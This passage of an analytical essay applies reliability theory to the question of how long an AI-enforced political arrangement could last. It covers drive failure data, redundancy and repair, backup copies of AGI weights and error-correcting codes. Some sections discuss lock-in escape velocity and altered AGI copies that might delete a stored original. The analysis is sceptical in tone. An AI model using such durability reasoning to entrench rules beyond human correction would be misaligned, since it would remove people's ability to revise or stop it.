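Suppose, for example, that 95% of a batch of devices are sound and fail at 1% a year. The other 5% contain a crack that takes time to grow, and their lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with β = 2 and a characteristic life of six months. The cracked devices' failure rate starts at zero, so the batch as a whole starts at about 1% a year. Its failure rate climbs to nearly 10% a year at around four months, then returns to about 1% by eighteen months because almost all the cracked devices have failed.

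The difference matters for burn-in, where Klutke and colleagues urge great care. In this batch, one month of burn-in would catch fewer than 3% of the cracked devices, while a year would catch about 98%. A manufacturer who believed the failure rate was highest on the first day might stop burn-in after a week. Elkins found that the risk for constitutions also rises before it falls, peaking at about age 15, so a quiet first decade is poor evidence that an institution has no founding defects.

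### Disk drives and AI hardware

The Backblaze records, which run from April 2013 to June 2026, give more detail on current computing hardware. Amer and Long analysed drives from 99 models, which had 31,881 failures in total. The rates below are failures divided by operating time at each age.

| Age of drive | Drive-years of operation | Failures | Failures per drive-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 367 | 107 | 29% |
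| Days 4–30 | 24,347 | 539 | 2.2% |
| Day 92 to 1 year | 332,479 | 3,275 | 1.0% |
| 2–3 years | 347,730 | 5,314 | 1.5% |
| 4–5 years | 217,375 | 4,041 | 1.9% |
| 6–7 years | 79,850 | 2,195 | 2.7% |
| 8–9 years | 34,432 | 632 | 1.8% |
| 9–10 years | 8,211 | 138 | 1.7% |

The failure rate falls steeply over the first weeks, so the criticism by Klutke and colleagues matters little in practice here, although daily records could miss a rise within the first few hours. After the first year, the rate climbs slowly. The wear-out hazard grows roughly as age to the power 0.57 in the fitted curve, compared with age squared in the ready-made bathtub curve that overpredicted failures.

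The drop after age eight is harder to explain. The sturdier models make up more of the fleet by then, but Amer and Long's fitted curve already accounts for that. It gives 883 expected failures in the ninth year of life, but only 632 occurred.

Few individual models follow this average curve. Amer and Long scaled one common curve by a single number for each model, but the scaled curves fitted only about half of the twelve models with the most failures. In the others, failures rose sharply after a quiet period, near age two in one model, age four in two and age six in another. Separate Weibull fits to 21 models gave β values from 0.57, which means a falling failure rate, to 4.04, which means a very steeply rising one.

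The sharp rises look like wear-out, but they could instead be due to something that happened in those particular years. Backblaze usually installs a given model over a year or two, so nearly all drives of that model turn four at about the same time. Amer and Long find that the data do not clearly separate the effect of age from that of the calendar year. The year does matter, since the whole fleet had 50% more failures in 2015 than their fitted curve implies, and 45% fewer in 2020.

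Steep rises were also a poor basis for forecasts. Giving each drive model its own wear-out curve improved the fit to past failures, but its forecasts were 50% to 73% too high overall. A flat stretch can be just as misleading. In separate fits to each calendar year, β stayed close to 1 from 2015 to 2021, so the hazard rate looked nearly constant, and an observer in 2021 could have concluded from seven years of data that disk drives don't wear out. From 2022 onwards, as the fleet aged, β ranged from 1.35 to 1.57.

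A drive's condition predicts failure better than its age does. Drives count their own errors, such as damaged sectors. Drives with no recorded warning failed at 0.4% a year, and those with at least one failed at 16.3%. This gap is partly due to policy, since the failures include drives that staff removed because of such warnings. Still, many drives evidently deteriorate before they fail, and they start to do so at widely varying ages, which helps keep the curve of failure rate against age shallow.

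Current AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, are too new to have a record of this length, but there are physical reasons to expect them to age. *Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) describes how sustained voltage slowly erodes the timing margins of a processor's transistors, and how radiation-induced memory errors become more frequent with temperature and time. This evidence concerns mechanisms and does not include measured failure rates for a working fleet.

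Operators may replace the chips before such ageing becomes visible. In Turyshev's model of a one-megawatt data centre in orbit, robots would make about 70 replacements a year because parts had failed or reached the end of their life, and another 323 to 349 as planned refreshes. The numbers are assumptions about a facility that doesn't exist, but any data centre that upgrades early will create the same confounder as the Navy's overhauls. Its failure records will show little wear-out because few chips will stay in service long enough to wear out.

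### How ageing parts produce a steady failure rate

A maintained system can also have a flat failure curve when its parts are replaced only after they fail. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts that last ten years on average, and a technician replaces each one when it fails. Over the long run, each position in the machine uses an average of one part every ten years. The machine therefore needs about 100 replacements a year, no matter how steeply each part's risk of failure rises with age.

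If all the parts start out new, the replacement rate takes time to settle at that rate. If their lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, it changes as follows.

| Years since the machine was new | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements per year | 9 | 200 | 38 | 143 | 70 | 120 | 109 | 104 |

The first replacements cluster around year ten, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The second are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.8 years, because each date depends on two uncertain lifetimes. By the tenth replacement the standard deviation is 6.3 years, so neighbouring generations overlap substantially. The machine then contains parts of every age, from new to nearly worn out, and the mix stays about the same from year to year.

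R. F. Drenick proved a general version of this in his 1960 paper *The Failure Law of Complex Equipment*. As the number of parts grows, the times between failures of a long-running machine approach the pattern produced by a constant hazard rate, even if every part wears out. The result requires that the parts fail independently, that no small group of parts accounts for most of the failures, and that each replacement is as good as the original.

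The submarine study fits this explanation. All the components with a flat failure rate followed by sudden wear-out were valves or worked like valves, so they had few ways to fail. More complex components tended to show a slow rise in failure rate because their parts wore out at different times. The only component that followed the full bathtub curve was an electromechanical device with many valves. Its early failures were mostly electrical, and its late ones were mostly in the valves.

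Backblaze's fleet behaves somewhat like Drenick's machine. From 2016 to mid-2026, its overall failure rate stayed between 0.9% and 2.0% a year, even though the typical drive became more likely to fail after its first year. Backblaze kept adding new drives as it removed old ones. The fleet also grew almost fivefold between 2016 and 2025, which kept its average age down, so a fleet of constant size would be a stricter test.

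A steady failure rate can still be high. The machine with 1,000 parts has a failure every three or four days for as long as it runs. If any single failure destroyed it, its chance of surviving a month would be about 1 in 4,000. Staggered part ages stop the rate from rising, but the machine's survival depends on whether it can tolerate each failure until the technician arrives.

### Fleets that wear out together

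Failures take much longer to become staggered when the parts have very similar lifetimes. If the standard deviation in the example is six months instead of two years, about 950 of the 1,000 parts fail between years nine and eleven. A workshop that can handle 100 replacements a year would face almost five times that number in each of those years. The failures of later generations would spread out slowly, and the yearly rate would still swing about 10% above and below its average after 600 years.

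The closest case in the Backblaze data is a three-terabyte Seagate drive, the ST3000DM001. Amer and Long give it the steepest wear-out of the 21 models they fitted separately, with β of 4.04 and a characteristic life of 2.9 years. On that curve, 19% of the drives would fail by age two and 97% by age four. Backblaze had 4,707 of them, and 1,708 failed in service. In 2014, when this model dominated the failures, the failure rate across the whole fleet was 6.4% a year, compared with 2.7% in 2015. Age and calendar time coincide here too, so something specific to that year may have contributed to the failures as well as age.

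Different kinds of parts can also age together if they share an environment. Chin and colleagues note that high temperatures make batteries degrade faster and processors less reliable. When an operator fills a data centre with one generation of chips in a single year, the chips can age together both because they have the same design and age and because they share a cooling system.

The obvious remedy is to stagger the installation from the start, by buying in several batches or retiring some parts early. Institutions do this too. US voters elect about a third of the Senate every two years, so the whole chamber never turns over at once. But staggering only works for things that can be replaced one at a time, which usually excludes airframes and founding texts.

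### Organisms whose death rate stays flat

Some animals replace their cells the way parts are replaced in Drenick's machine. *Diversity of ageing across the tree of life*, a 2014 paper by the biologist Owen Jones and colleagues, compared death rates in 46 species. The rates rose with age in many of them, including humans, but stayed flat in others and fell in a few, such as the desert tortoise. *Hydra*, a freshwater polyp about a centimetre long, had one of the flattest rates. Jones and colleagues estimated that 5% of a laboratory population of *Hydra* would still be alive after 1,400 years.

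The estimate assumes that the death rate seen over a few years would never change, because nobody has watched a hydra for anything like that long. The disk drives that seemed not to age until 2022 are a reason for caution about this assumption. Even if it holds, hydras kept in a laboratory with regular food and no predators would have a constant hazard of about 0.2% a year and a half-life of about 320 years. The chance of one reaching 10,000 years would be about 1 in 2 billion.

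The hydra stays young by continually replacing its cells. Stem cells in the middle of its body keep dividing, and older cells move towards the tentacles and the foot, where the animal sheds them. Most of its body turns over within weeks, so few working cells have time to accumulate much damage. In a related species, *Hydra oligactis*, renewal can falter when cold weather triggers sexual reproduction. Its stem cells then dwindle, and many of the animals deteriorate and die within months.

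Hydra is good evidence that a complex system need not wear out. Its parts are perishable and it has no protected core that lasts for centuries, yet its death rate does not measurably rise with age. A machine therefore does not strictly need durable components to avoid wear-out if its parts are replaced quickly and thoroughly enough.

The hydra is much weaker evidence that engineers could build such a machine. Each hydra stem cell carries both the instructions and the machinery for making more cells, so the animal's repair system renews itself along with the rest of its body. A data centre depends on outside chip factories, power companies and technicians, and it would age if any of them declined. To match the hydra, its owners would have to maintain that whole supply chain too. They would also have to meet a stricter standard, because an AI-enforced arrangement has to keep enforcing the same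 rules, whereas a hydra only has to stay alive.

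## Redundancy, repair and the condition for lasting indefinitely

The failure rate of Drenick's machine stays steady even though its parts age. Conversely, a system can age even though none of its parts do, if it has redundancy (more parts than the task needs, so that some can fail without the whole failing) and nobody replaces the parts that fail.

### How spare units produce ageing

Take two identical units, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails at a constant rate λ, so an old unit is no more likely to fail than a new one. Nobody repairs them, and the system lasts until both have failed. By age t, each unit has failed with probability 1 − exp(−λt), and squaring this gives the chance that both have. The survival probability and the hazard rate of the system are therefore:

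S(t) = 2·exp(−λt) − exp(−2λt)

h(t) = 2λ·(1 − exp(−λt)) / (2 − exp(−λt))

The system's hazard rate rises from 0 towards λ as it ages. The system can fail only when it is down to its last unit, and it then fails at rate λ. Its hazard rate at any age is therefore λ multiplied by the share of surviving systems that have lost their spare. If λ is 0.1 a year, that share is 17% after one year, 77% after ten and 93% after twenty.

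| Age in years | Hazard rate per year, one unit | Two units | Five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Extra units make the system safer at every age, but they also make its hazard rate grow by a larger factor as it ages. From year one to year ten, the rate grows by a factor of four to five with two units and almost 900 with five.

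Without repair, redundant units add surprisingly little to a system's life. Suppose units fail independently at a constant rate λ, and the system runs until the last one fails. While k units are working, the average wait for the next failure is 1/(kλ), so a system that starts with n units has a mean life of (1/λ)·(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n). If a single unit lasts 10 years on average, the system lasts 15 years with two units, 23 with five and 75 with a thousand. Once there are many units, having ten times as many adds only about 23 years.

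### The reliability theory of ageing

In *The Quest for the General Theory of Aging and Longevity*, Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2018) base a general theory of ageing on this result. Many biologists explain the ageing of an animal by the ageing of its organs, the ageing of organs by that of cells, and so on. This explanation eventually reaches atoms, which do not age, so at some level ageing has to arise from parts that don't age. Gavrilov and Gavrilova argue that this happens because organisms use up their redundancy.

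*Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes other researchers' model, in which an organism consists of several blocks. Each block contains interchangeable elements that the organism cannot replace. A block fails when its last element fails, and the organism dies as soon as any block fails. An organism with no spare elements would die of its first defect, so it could not accumulate damage and its death rate would stay flat with age.

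If all the elements work at birth, the model's hazard rate at first grows as a power of age, as it does for many machines. Human death rates instead grow exponentially, doubling about every eight years from middle age. The model produces exponential growth if many elements are already defective at birth, so Gavrilov and Gavrilova infer that living things start life with a lot of damage. The model also predicts that the death rate levels off in extreme old age, when the survivors have no spares left. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed something like this in his tables, where the yearly death rate stayed close to 25% from age 92.

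The evidence from very old people is less certain than the rest. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) cautions that measurement errors and selection may distort the data beyond age 100. A plateau in death rates could also appear because frail people die earlier. The same doubt applies to the levelling-off among premodern states, and loss of redundancy might also explain it.

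Flietner and colleagues also criticise the model for treating parts as independent units with fixed failure rates. Their own model represents the body as a network of health indicators, each of which is more likely to fail and slower to recover when its neighbours are damaged. This is probably closer to biology, but it doesn't affect the simpler model's main point that a system can wear out even if none of its parts do.

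The same point applies to institutions. Suppose that five founders are the only people who can say what an institution's rules mean, and that each has a 10% chance of dying or leaving each year, whatever their age. The institution ages exactly as in the last column of the table. An observer who checked only whether it still worked would see no change until the fifth founder died or left.

The theory depends on the elements being irreplaceable. Kirkwood notes that repair or renewal would lead to a different model.

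### What repair adds

Now suppose that a technician repairs failed units at a rate r, so a repair takes 1/r years on average. Li (2016), in *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System with Different Failure Rate & Repair Rate*, derives the mean life of the two-unit system:

mean life = (3λ + r) / (2λ²)

With no repair (r = 0), the mean life is 3/(2λ), or 15 years for λ = 0.1 a year. When a repair takes a day on average, r is 365 a year and the mean life is about 18,000 years.

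The gain is large because the second unit rarely fails while the first is being repaired. While both units are working, one of them fails every five years on average. The probability that the other fails before the technician finishes the repair is λ/(λ + r), or about 1 in 3,650. The system therefore goes through about 3,650 repairs, on average, before both units are down. At one repair every five years or so, that takes a little over 18,000 years.

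| Average repair time | Mean life of two units, each failing at 10% a year |
|---|---|
| No repair | 15 years |
| One year | 65 years |
| One month | 615 years |
| One day | 18,000 years |
| One hour | 440,000 years |

Repair also stops the ageing. The hazard rate still starts at zero, but with one-day repairs it levels off within about a week at roughly 1 in 18,000 a year. By then, about 1 in 1,800 systems has one unit out of action, and that share stays constant because technicians restore units as fast as they fail.

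Redundancy and repair extend a system's life far more together than separately. A single unit with one-day repairs still fails every ten years on average. Without repairs, adding a third unit raises the system's mean life only from 15 years to 18. But if technicians repair each failed unit in a day on average, the three-unit system has a mean life of about 44 million years.

These figures depend on the mean repair time, but hardly on how repair times vary around it. *Reliability Considerations for a Two Element Redundant System with Generalized Repair Times* reports that the gain from repair depends mainly on the failure rate multiplied by the mean repair time. Rare long repairs can raise that mean substantially. If 999 repairs in 1,000 take about a day and the other takes 1,000 days, the mean repair time doubles to about two days, and the mean life drops from 18,000 years to a little under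 10,000. An institution that normally replaces a judge within weeks but is occasionally deadlocked for three years could face much of its risk during the deadlocks.

A failure must also be detected before it can be repaired. Li gives the example of two cooling fans, either of which can do all the cooling. If a fan fails and the control system detects it, the other fan takes over. If the failure goes undetected, the whole system fails. In the two-unit example, if 1% of failures go undetected and immediately bring down the system, the mean life falls from 18,000 years to about 490. Instant repair would raise it only to 500, and adding a third unit would shorten it, because three units have more undetected failures than two. These failures are a residual hazard, the part of the hazard rate that more copies and faster repair do not remove.

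A repaired system can also run out of spares. Finkelstein and Vaupel (2006), in *The relative tail of longevity and the mean remaining lifetime*, treat perfect repair as replacing the failed component from a stock of standby units, which do not fail while they wait. Suppose one unit is running, with the usual 10% chance of failing each year, and nine are on standby. The system lasts 100 years on average, compared with 29 if all ten units run from the start. But its hazard rate climbs from zero to 0.4% a year at age 50, 2.7% at age 100 and 5.8% at age 200, so a finite stock of spares delays ageing without preventing it. An AI-enforced arrangement with a warehouse of chips and no chip factory would also have a rising hazard rate, even if its technicians never made a mistake.

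### The condition for lasting for ever

A pair of units with one-day repairs does not wear out in any practical sense, and its mean time to failure of 18,000 years is longer than any institution has lasted. But its hazard rate stays constant, so its chance of lasting a million years is about 2 in a trillion trillion.

The chance of lasting forever is exp(−H), where H is now the cumulative hazard over all time. This chance is above zero only if H is finite. Any constant hazard rate, however small, makes H infinite, so the rate has to fall. It also has to fall fast enough to keep H finite, as the following table shows for three hazard rates that start in year one.

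| Hazard rate per year at age t | Chance of surviving to year 1,000 | To year 1 million | To year 1 trillion | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, constant | 37% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0 |
| 0.1/t | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.1/t² | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A system whose failure rate is 0.1/t, where t is its age in years, has no chance of lasting forever, even though the rate falls to one in ten million a year by the millionth year. Each tenfold increase in age adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, which therefore grows without limit. If the rate is 0.1/t² instead, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.1, so the system has some chance of lasting forever.

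A system can meet the condition despite early failures. In the worked example of the bathtub curve, they added only 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, so a system with no other hazard would have a 61% chance of lasting forever. Random failures, which form the flat and apparently harmless part of the curve, make the condition difficult to meet.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, expresses the same condition in yearly survival probabilities, which have to approach 1 quickly enough. He measures a falling risk by its "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If the hazard falls as 1/t², the years at risk total 1.64, so a system with a 90% chance of surviving its first year would have an 84% chance of surviving for ever. If the hazard falls only slightly faster than 1/t, say as 1/t to the power 1.01, the years at risk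 total about 100 and the same system's chance of surviving for ever is about 1 in 40,000.

### Copies that grow with the logarithm of time

Adding copies every year is one way to keep lowering the risk. Eubanks imagines storing data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, each in a different place. Every year the owner restores any drive that failed. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data have a 29% chance of surviving forever. Nearly all the risk is in the first few years, when there are few copies.

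Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that much slower growth is enough. They assume that each copy has a fixed chance µ of disappearing in a year, that losses are independent, and that surviving copies are used to replace lost ones before the next year. With N copies, the chance of losing all of them in one year is µ^N. The chance of surviving forever is the product of (1 − µ^N) over all years, which is above zero only if the yearly risks µ^N have a finite sum.

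With a fixed number of copies, the same risk recurs every year and the sum is infinite. Now let the number of copies grow as the logarithm of time, to some base a. One more copy is then needed each time the elapsed time has multiplied by a. Using the rules for logarithms, the risk in year t becomes:

µ^(log_a t) = t^(−ln(1/µ) / ln a)

A sum of powers of t is finite only if the exponent is below −1. Here that requires ln(1/µ) to be greater than ln a, so a must be less than 1/µ. If each copy has a 1% chance of loss per year, 1/µ is 100, and the owner must keep adding a copy each time the elapsed time grows by a fixed factor smaller than 100, such as 50.

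Suppose an owner starts with three copies, adds a fourth after 125,000 years, and then adds another each time the elapsed time grows fiftyfold.

| Years since the start | Copies | Yearly chance of losing all | Cumulative hazard added | Chance of surviving to the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 125,000 | 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.125 | 88% |
| 125,000 to 6.25 million | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.061 | 83% |
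| 6.25 million to 312.5 million | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.031 | 81% |
| 312.5 million to 15.6 billion | 6 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.015 | 79% |
| All later years | 7 or more | lower still | 0.015 | 78% |

After the first period, each period lasts fifty times as long as the one before, but the yearly risk is a hundred times lower, so each adds half as much to the cumulative hazard. The total over all time is about 0.25, which gives a chance of lasting forever of exp(−0.25), or about 78%. If the owner waited for a hundredfold increase each time, every period would add almost the same amount, so the chance of lasting forever would be zero.

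Under this scheme, the owner has only eight copies after a trillion years and has to replace one about every twelve years. An owner who kept three copies throughout would have a 37% chance of reaching a million years and practically no chance of reaching a billion.

Regular replacement makes this possible. If the owner checked the three original copies only once a century, each would have a 63% chance of disappearing between checks, and the chance of losing all three in the first century would be 25%. With yearly checks, that chance would be 1 in 10,000. The checking system can fail too, by overlooking a loss or making a bad copy. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent checking systems, with a higher-level system to replace the faulty ones. They suggest letting the number of checking systems grow with the logarithm of time as well.

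Each copy might also become safer as storage improves. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that if the risk to a single copy falls faster than 1/t, it has some chance of lasting forever without backups. If lost copies are replaced every year, a fixed number of copies can have that chance even when the risk to each falls more slowly. For example, if the risk to each copy falls as 1/√t, the risk of losing all three copies in the same year falls as 1/t^1.5. The sum of that risk over all years is finite, so the set has some chance of lasting forever.

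The theorem applies to independent losses. If there is also a constant yearly chance of losing every copy together, however small, the chance of lasting forever falls to zero. Physics also limits how many copies anyone can make. Within those limits, Sandberg and Armstrong have shown that a well-run archive need not end through the accidental loss of separate copies.

Eubanks notes that copies help only if the survival of any one of them counts as survival, which it would not for an original oil painting. The theorem applies directly to the stored copies of the AGI's weights in MacAskill's Forethought essay, but not to the AI-enforced arrangement's control of the police and the army. If one copy of the weights remained in a vault after a revolution, the data would have survived but the arrangement would have failed, because nobody would be carrying out its rules. To benefit fully from the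 theorem, the arrangement would need several separate enforcement systems, each able to restore the others.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, in which each stage in power is twice as long as the last, also relies on a falling hazard rate. Suppose his rulers have a 95% chance of surviving each stage, instead of the 90% assumed earlier. Their chance of surviving seventeen stages, or 1.3 million years, is 0.95 to the power 17, or about 42%.

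That is an impressive figure for a regime that began with a ten-year plan, but its chance of survival still tends to zero, because every stage adds 0.051 to the cumulative hazard and the number of stages has no limit. The yearly hazard is roughly 0.07 divided by the age of the regime, so it falls as 1/t, which is just too slow to keep the cumulative hazard finite. To have a chance of lasting for ever, the rulers must also reduce the risk per stage fast enough that the risks over all the stages have a finite sum.

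| Risk per stage, starting at 5% | Chance of surviving 17 stages (1.3 million years) | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 42% | 0 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/(stage number) | 84% | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth each stage | 65% | 60% |
| Halves each stage | 90% | 90% |

The second and third rows show that having a chance of lasting for ever may matter little in practice. A regime whose risk falls in proportion to 1/(stage number) has no chance of lasting for ever, yet it is more likely to reach 1.3 million years than one whose risk falls by a tenth each stage. Its chance of survival would stay higher for thousands more doublings, far beyond any physically meaningful length of time. For a regime on Earth, the practical question is how long its yearly risk can keep halving.

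MacAskill gives some reasons why the risk would fall. He expects advanced AI to forecast threats better and help leaders avoid mistakes, and he expects upheavals caused by new technology to end once society has discovered nearly everything it can. But the end of discovery would also mean that the rulers can no longer count on new technology to make them safer, so their risk may settle at whatever level remains.

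The result is very different if the yearly risk stops falling early. Suppose it halves with each stage for the first ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and then stays at 1 in 100,000. By then the regime has survived for longer than recorded history and is extremely safe by any present standard, but its chance of reaching 1.3 million years is about 1 in 760,000, compared with 42% if the halving continues.

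No known population of institutions has a hazard rate that falls in the required way. To have a 95% chance of surviving each stage, a regime between 30 and 70 years old needs a hazard of about 0.13% a year. Elkins estimated a hazard of about 2% a year for national constitutions at age 50, and neither listed companies nor premodern states became safer with age. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have achieved escape velocity for some of their values, which have lasted in modified form for 250 years. That is possible, but the US constitution is a rare survivor among hundreds, so its success is weak evidence about the prospects of a new one. The case for escape velocity rests on the expectation that AI will give rulers tools that no earlier rulers had.

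In a later essay, *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes a benign version. The leading country could pause frontier AI development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders found they needed more time. Or it could call a month-long global convention, which might adopt a constitution for one year while it continued to deliberate. Each short, feasible step would make room for a longer one. He hopes this would lead to viatopia, his word for a society on course for a nearly ideal future.

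Jacob Watts, commenting on the essay, argued that the two versions differ because rulers who want power have the same motive at every stage, and power helps them get more of it. People who are pausing to reflect may change their minds about reflection, so it is less clear why their pauses should lengthen. Watts added that a series of conventions, each binding the world for longer than the last, would be a gradual form of lock-in. Rulers could also change their aims over the centuries, or hand over to successors who want something else. The calculation includes all of this in the 5%.

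### Being many and being smart

Eubanks compares two general strategies, of which making copies and improving control are examples. He calls the first "multiple independent copies". Life on Earth uses this strategy, with vast numbers of organisms that differ in where they live, what they eat and what they can withstand. The second is a single intelligent system, such as a civilisation that acts as a unit. It has no copies to fall back on, so it has to predict and avoid dangers, and it must keep getting better at this for its yearly risk to keep falling.

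Eubanks illustrates the difference with a game. On each turn the environment is safe, deadly or neutral, and the player decides whether to act or wait without knowing which it is. Acting on a safe turn earns another year of life, and acting on a deadly one ends the game. The player can wait as often as it likes, but to win it has to keep finding safe turns forever. It only needs to understand the environment well enough to recognise some of them.

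Suppose that odd-numbered turns are safe, except that every odd multiple of 999 is deadly. A single player that has learned to act on odd turns dies on turn 999, after 998 turns consistent with its rule. A varied population probably contains some members that happen to wait on that turn. They survive and multiply until turn 2,997, when the same thing happens again. The population can survive without foreseeing the exception, but a single system has to discover it from other evidence because its first mistake is fatal.

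A single intelligent system must also predict its own behavior. Over a long enough time it will have to replace its parts and revise its rules, and one revision might lead it to abandon the rule that keeps it running. Eubanks connects this with Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Similarly, no general procedure can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether the system will eventually destroy itself.

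Eubanks goes too far when he quantifies this by multiplying the system's chance of survival by 1 − Ω. Ω, defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. Its value depends on the programming language, and nobody would choose the program for a civilisation at random. Eubanks acknowledges that the theorems do not prevent anyone from predicting what a particular program will do. Engineers can restrict a system to designs they know how to check.

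They can also check changes after making them, as MacAskill proposes to do with the stored original AGI, so nobody has to work out every revision in advance. This is the same kind of repair as before, and it has the same time limit. The original has to discover a harmful change before the altered systems do something irreversible, such as deleting the original.

Eubanks concludes that both strategies can work but that having many independent copies is more robust. Life seems to support him, since it has lasted billions of years while individual species have come and gone. But life has survived by changing. Descendants differ from their ancestors in almost every respect, and nothing requires them to preserve what their ancestors valued.

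An AI-enforced arrangement cannot use variation so freely. Identical copies of one AGI protect it against fires and broken disks, but they would all act on turn 999. Copies that differ enough to disagree about turn 999 might also disagree about what the constitution means. If the dissenting copy survives, the arrangement that lasts may not be the one the founders made.

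## Error correction in storage and computation

An arrangement that must keep enforcing the same rules needs copies that stay identical. Sandberg and Armstrong's calculation covers lost copies, but a copy can also change without being lost. A damaged copy may look like a good one, and if its owner uses it to replace a lost copy, the damage spreads.

### How digital copies avoid cumulative decay

Digital storage limits damage partly by using discrete symbols. Suppose a device stores a number as a voltage between 0 and 1, and each copy adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 100 copies, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so little is left of the original number. Now suppose the device stores only zeros and ones, and rounds each voltage to the nearer of the two before copying it. An error then matters only if it exceeds 0.5 in a single step, and the chance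 of that is about 1 in 130 billion trillion. Rounding removes smaller errors before they can add up.

Rounding cannot help once a bit has flipped from 0 to 1 or back. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated how an uncorrected memory decays. If a stored bit flips with probability ε in each cycle, its chance of being right after s cycles is

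1/2 + 1/2·(1 − 2ε)^s

If ε is one in a million, the bit has a 99% chance of being correct after 10,000 cycles, 57% after a million, and 50% after ten million, which is no better than guessing.

The remedy is to store each bit more than once, compare the copies at intervals and rewrite any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two have flipped since the last check. If each flips with probability p between checks, independently of the others, the chance of that is

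3p²·(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p²

For p = one in a million, this is 3 in a trillion. The table shows the chance that a single bit is wrong if p is the risk per year.

| Years | One copy | Three copies, never checked | Three copies, checked and rewritten every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 1 trillion | 3 in 1 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 43% | 40% | 3 in 1 million |
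| 10 million | 50% | 50% | 3 in 100,000 |

Checking and rewriting the three copies every year keeps the hazard rate constant at 3 in a trillion. If the checks stop, the copies wear out as flipped bits accumulate, and the hazard rate climbs roughly in proportion to age. After a million years, the vote is hardly more reliable than a single copy.

That rate is for one bit, but a large AI model with a terabyte of weights has 8 trillion, so three copies with yearly votes would still produce about 24 wrong bits a year. Five copies would produce one wrong bit every 12,500 years, and seven would produce one every 3.6 billion years. Each extra pair of copies makes errors hundreds of thousands of times rarer, as long as the copies fail independently.

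Owners can do better still with checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data, and almost any change to the block changes it. With a trustworthy checksum, the owner can recognise an intact copy even if most copies are damaged, so the data survive as long as one good copy remains. A damaged copy can then be treated as a lost one, as Sandberg and Armstrong's calculation requires.

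### What Shannon's theorem adds

Making whole copies is a wasteful way to add redundancy. A code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 protects four bits of data with three check bits. Each check bit records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Both this code and storing three copies can correct a single error, but the code adds 75% to the storage needed, while the extra copies add 200%.

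Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 gives the limit for codes of this kind. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the smallest workable number of stored bits per bit of data is

1 / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

When 1% of bits flip between checks, the minimum extra storage needed for reliable recovery is about 9%, according to Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem. With slightly more than that, a designer can make the chance of an error as small as desired by coding the data in longer blocks. Under simple repetition, each further gain in reliability requires another copy of all the data. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* relies on the theorem for its claim that storage errors can be extremely unlikely even over billions of years. The theorem doesn't supply the codes, but the best current ones come close to the limit.

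Shannon's result leaves a hazard above zero, because any block of finite length may contain more errors than its code can correct. It also assumes that the decoding equipment makes no errors.

### How well real archives do

Rosenthal (2008), in *Bit Preservation*, sets a target of an even chance that every bit of a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) survives for a century. If bits flip independently at a constant rate, each needs a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. Such a rate is hard to confirm because of the paradox that NIST describes. Even a thousand of these systems, all full, would produce only about five flipped bits in a year.

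He reports that storage systems of the time fell short by a factor of at least a billion. At the physics laboratory CERN, a program wrote about 97 petabytes of test files and checked them over six months. Roughly 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently wrong, though the systems had reported no error. Most of these systems used RAID, which spreads data over several disks with enough redundancy to rebuild a failed one.

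In theory, a few more copies would close this gap. If three archives independently corrupt data at CERN's rate and their owners compare them every six months, a petabyte has about a 58% chance of losing at least one byte over the century. With five archives, that chance falls to about 1 in 300 million.

Rosenthal doubts that real archives would do so well. Measurements show that failures are strongly correlated, and the software that checks and repairs the copies has bugs. *Keeping Bits Safe*, a later article, cites a study of the RAID algorithms then in use, which found that every one had flaws that could lose data. Rosenthal also worries about cost, but that matters less here. Keeping a petabyte online cost about a million dollars a year in 2008, which a government guarding its constitution could easily afford.

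### Computing with parts that fail

An AI-enforced arrangement has to run its AI as well as store it, and a calculation can go wrong at any step. The next step uses the wrong result as input, so errors accumulate. Voting on intermediate results could correct these errors, but the circuits that count the votes can fail too.

Von Neumann took up this problem in his 1952 lectures, which appeared in print in 1956. He considered a majority gate, a component with three inputs that outputs whichever value appears at least twice, but which gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

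η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)·(3η² − 2η³)

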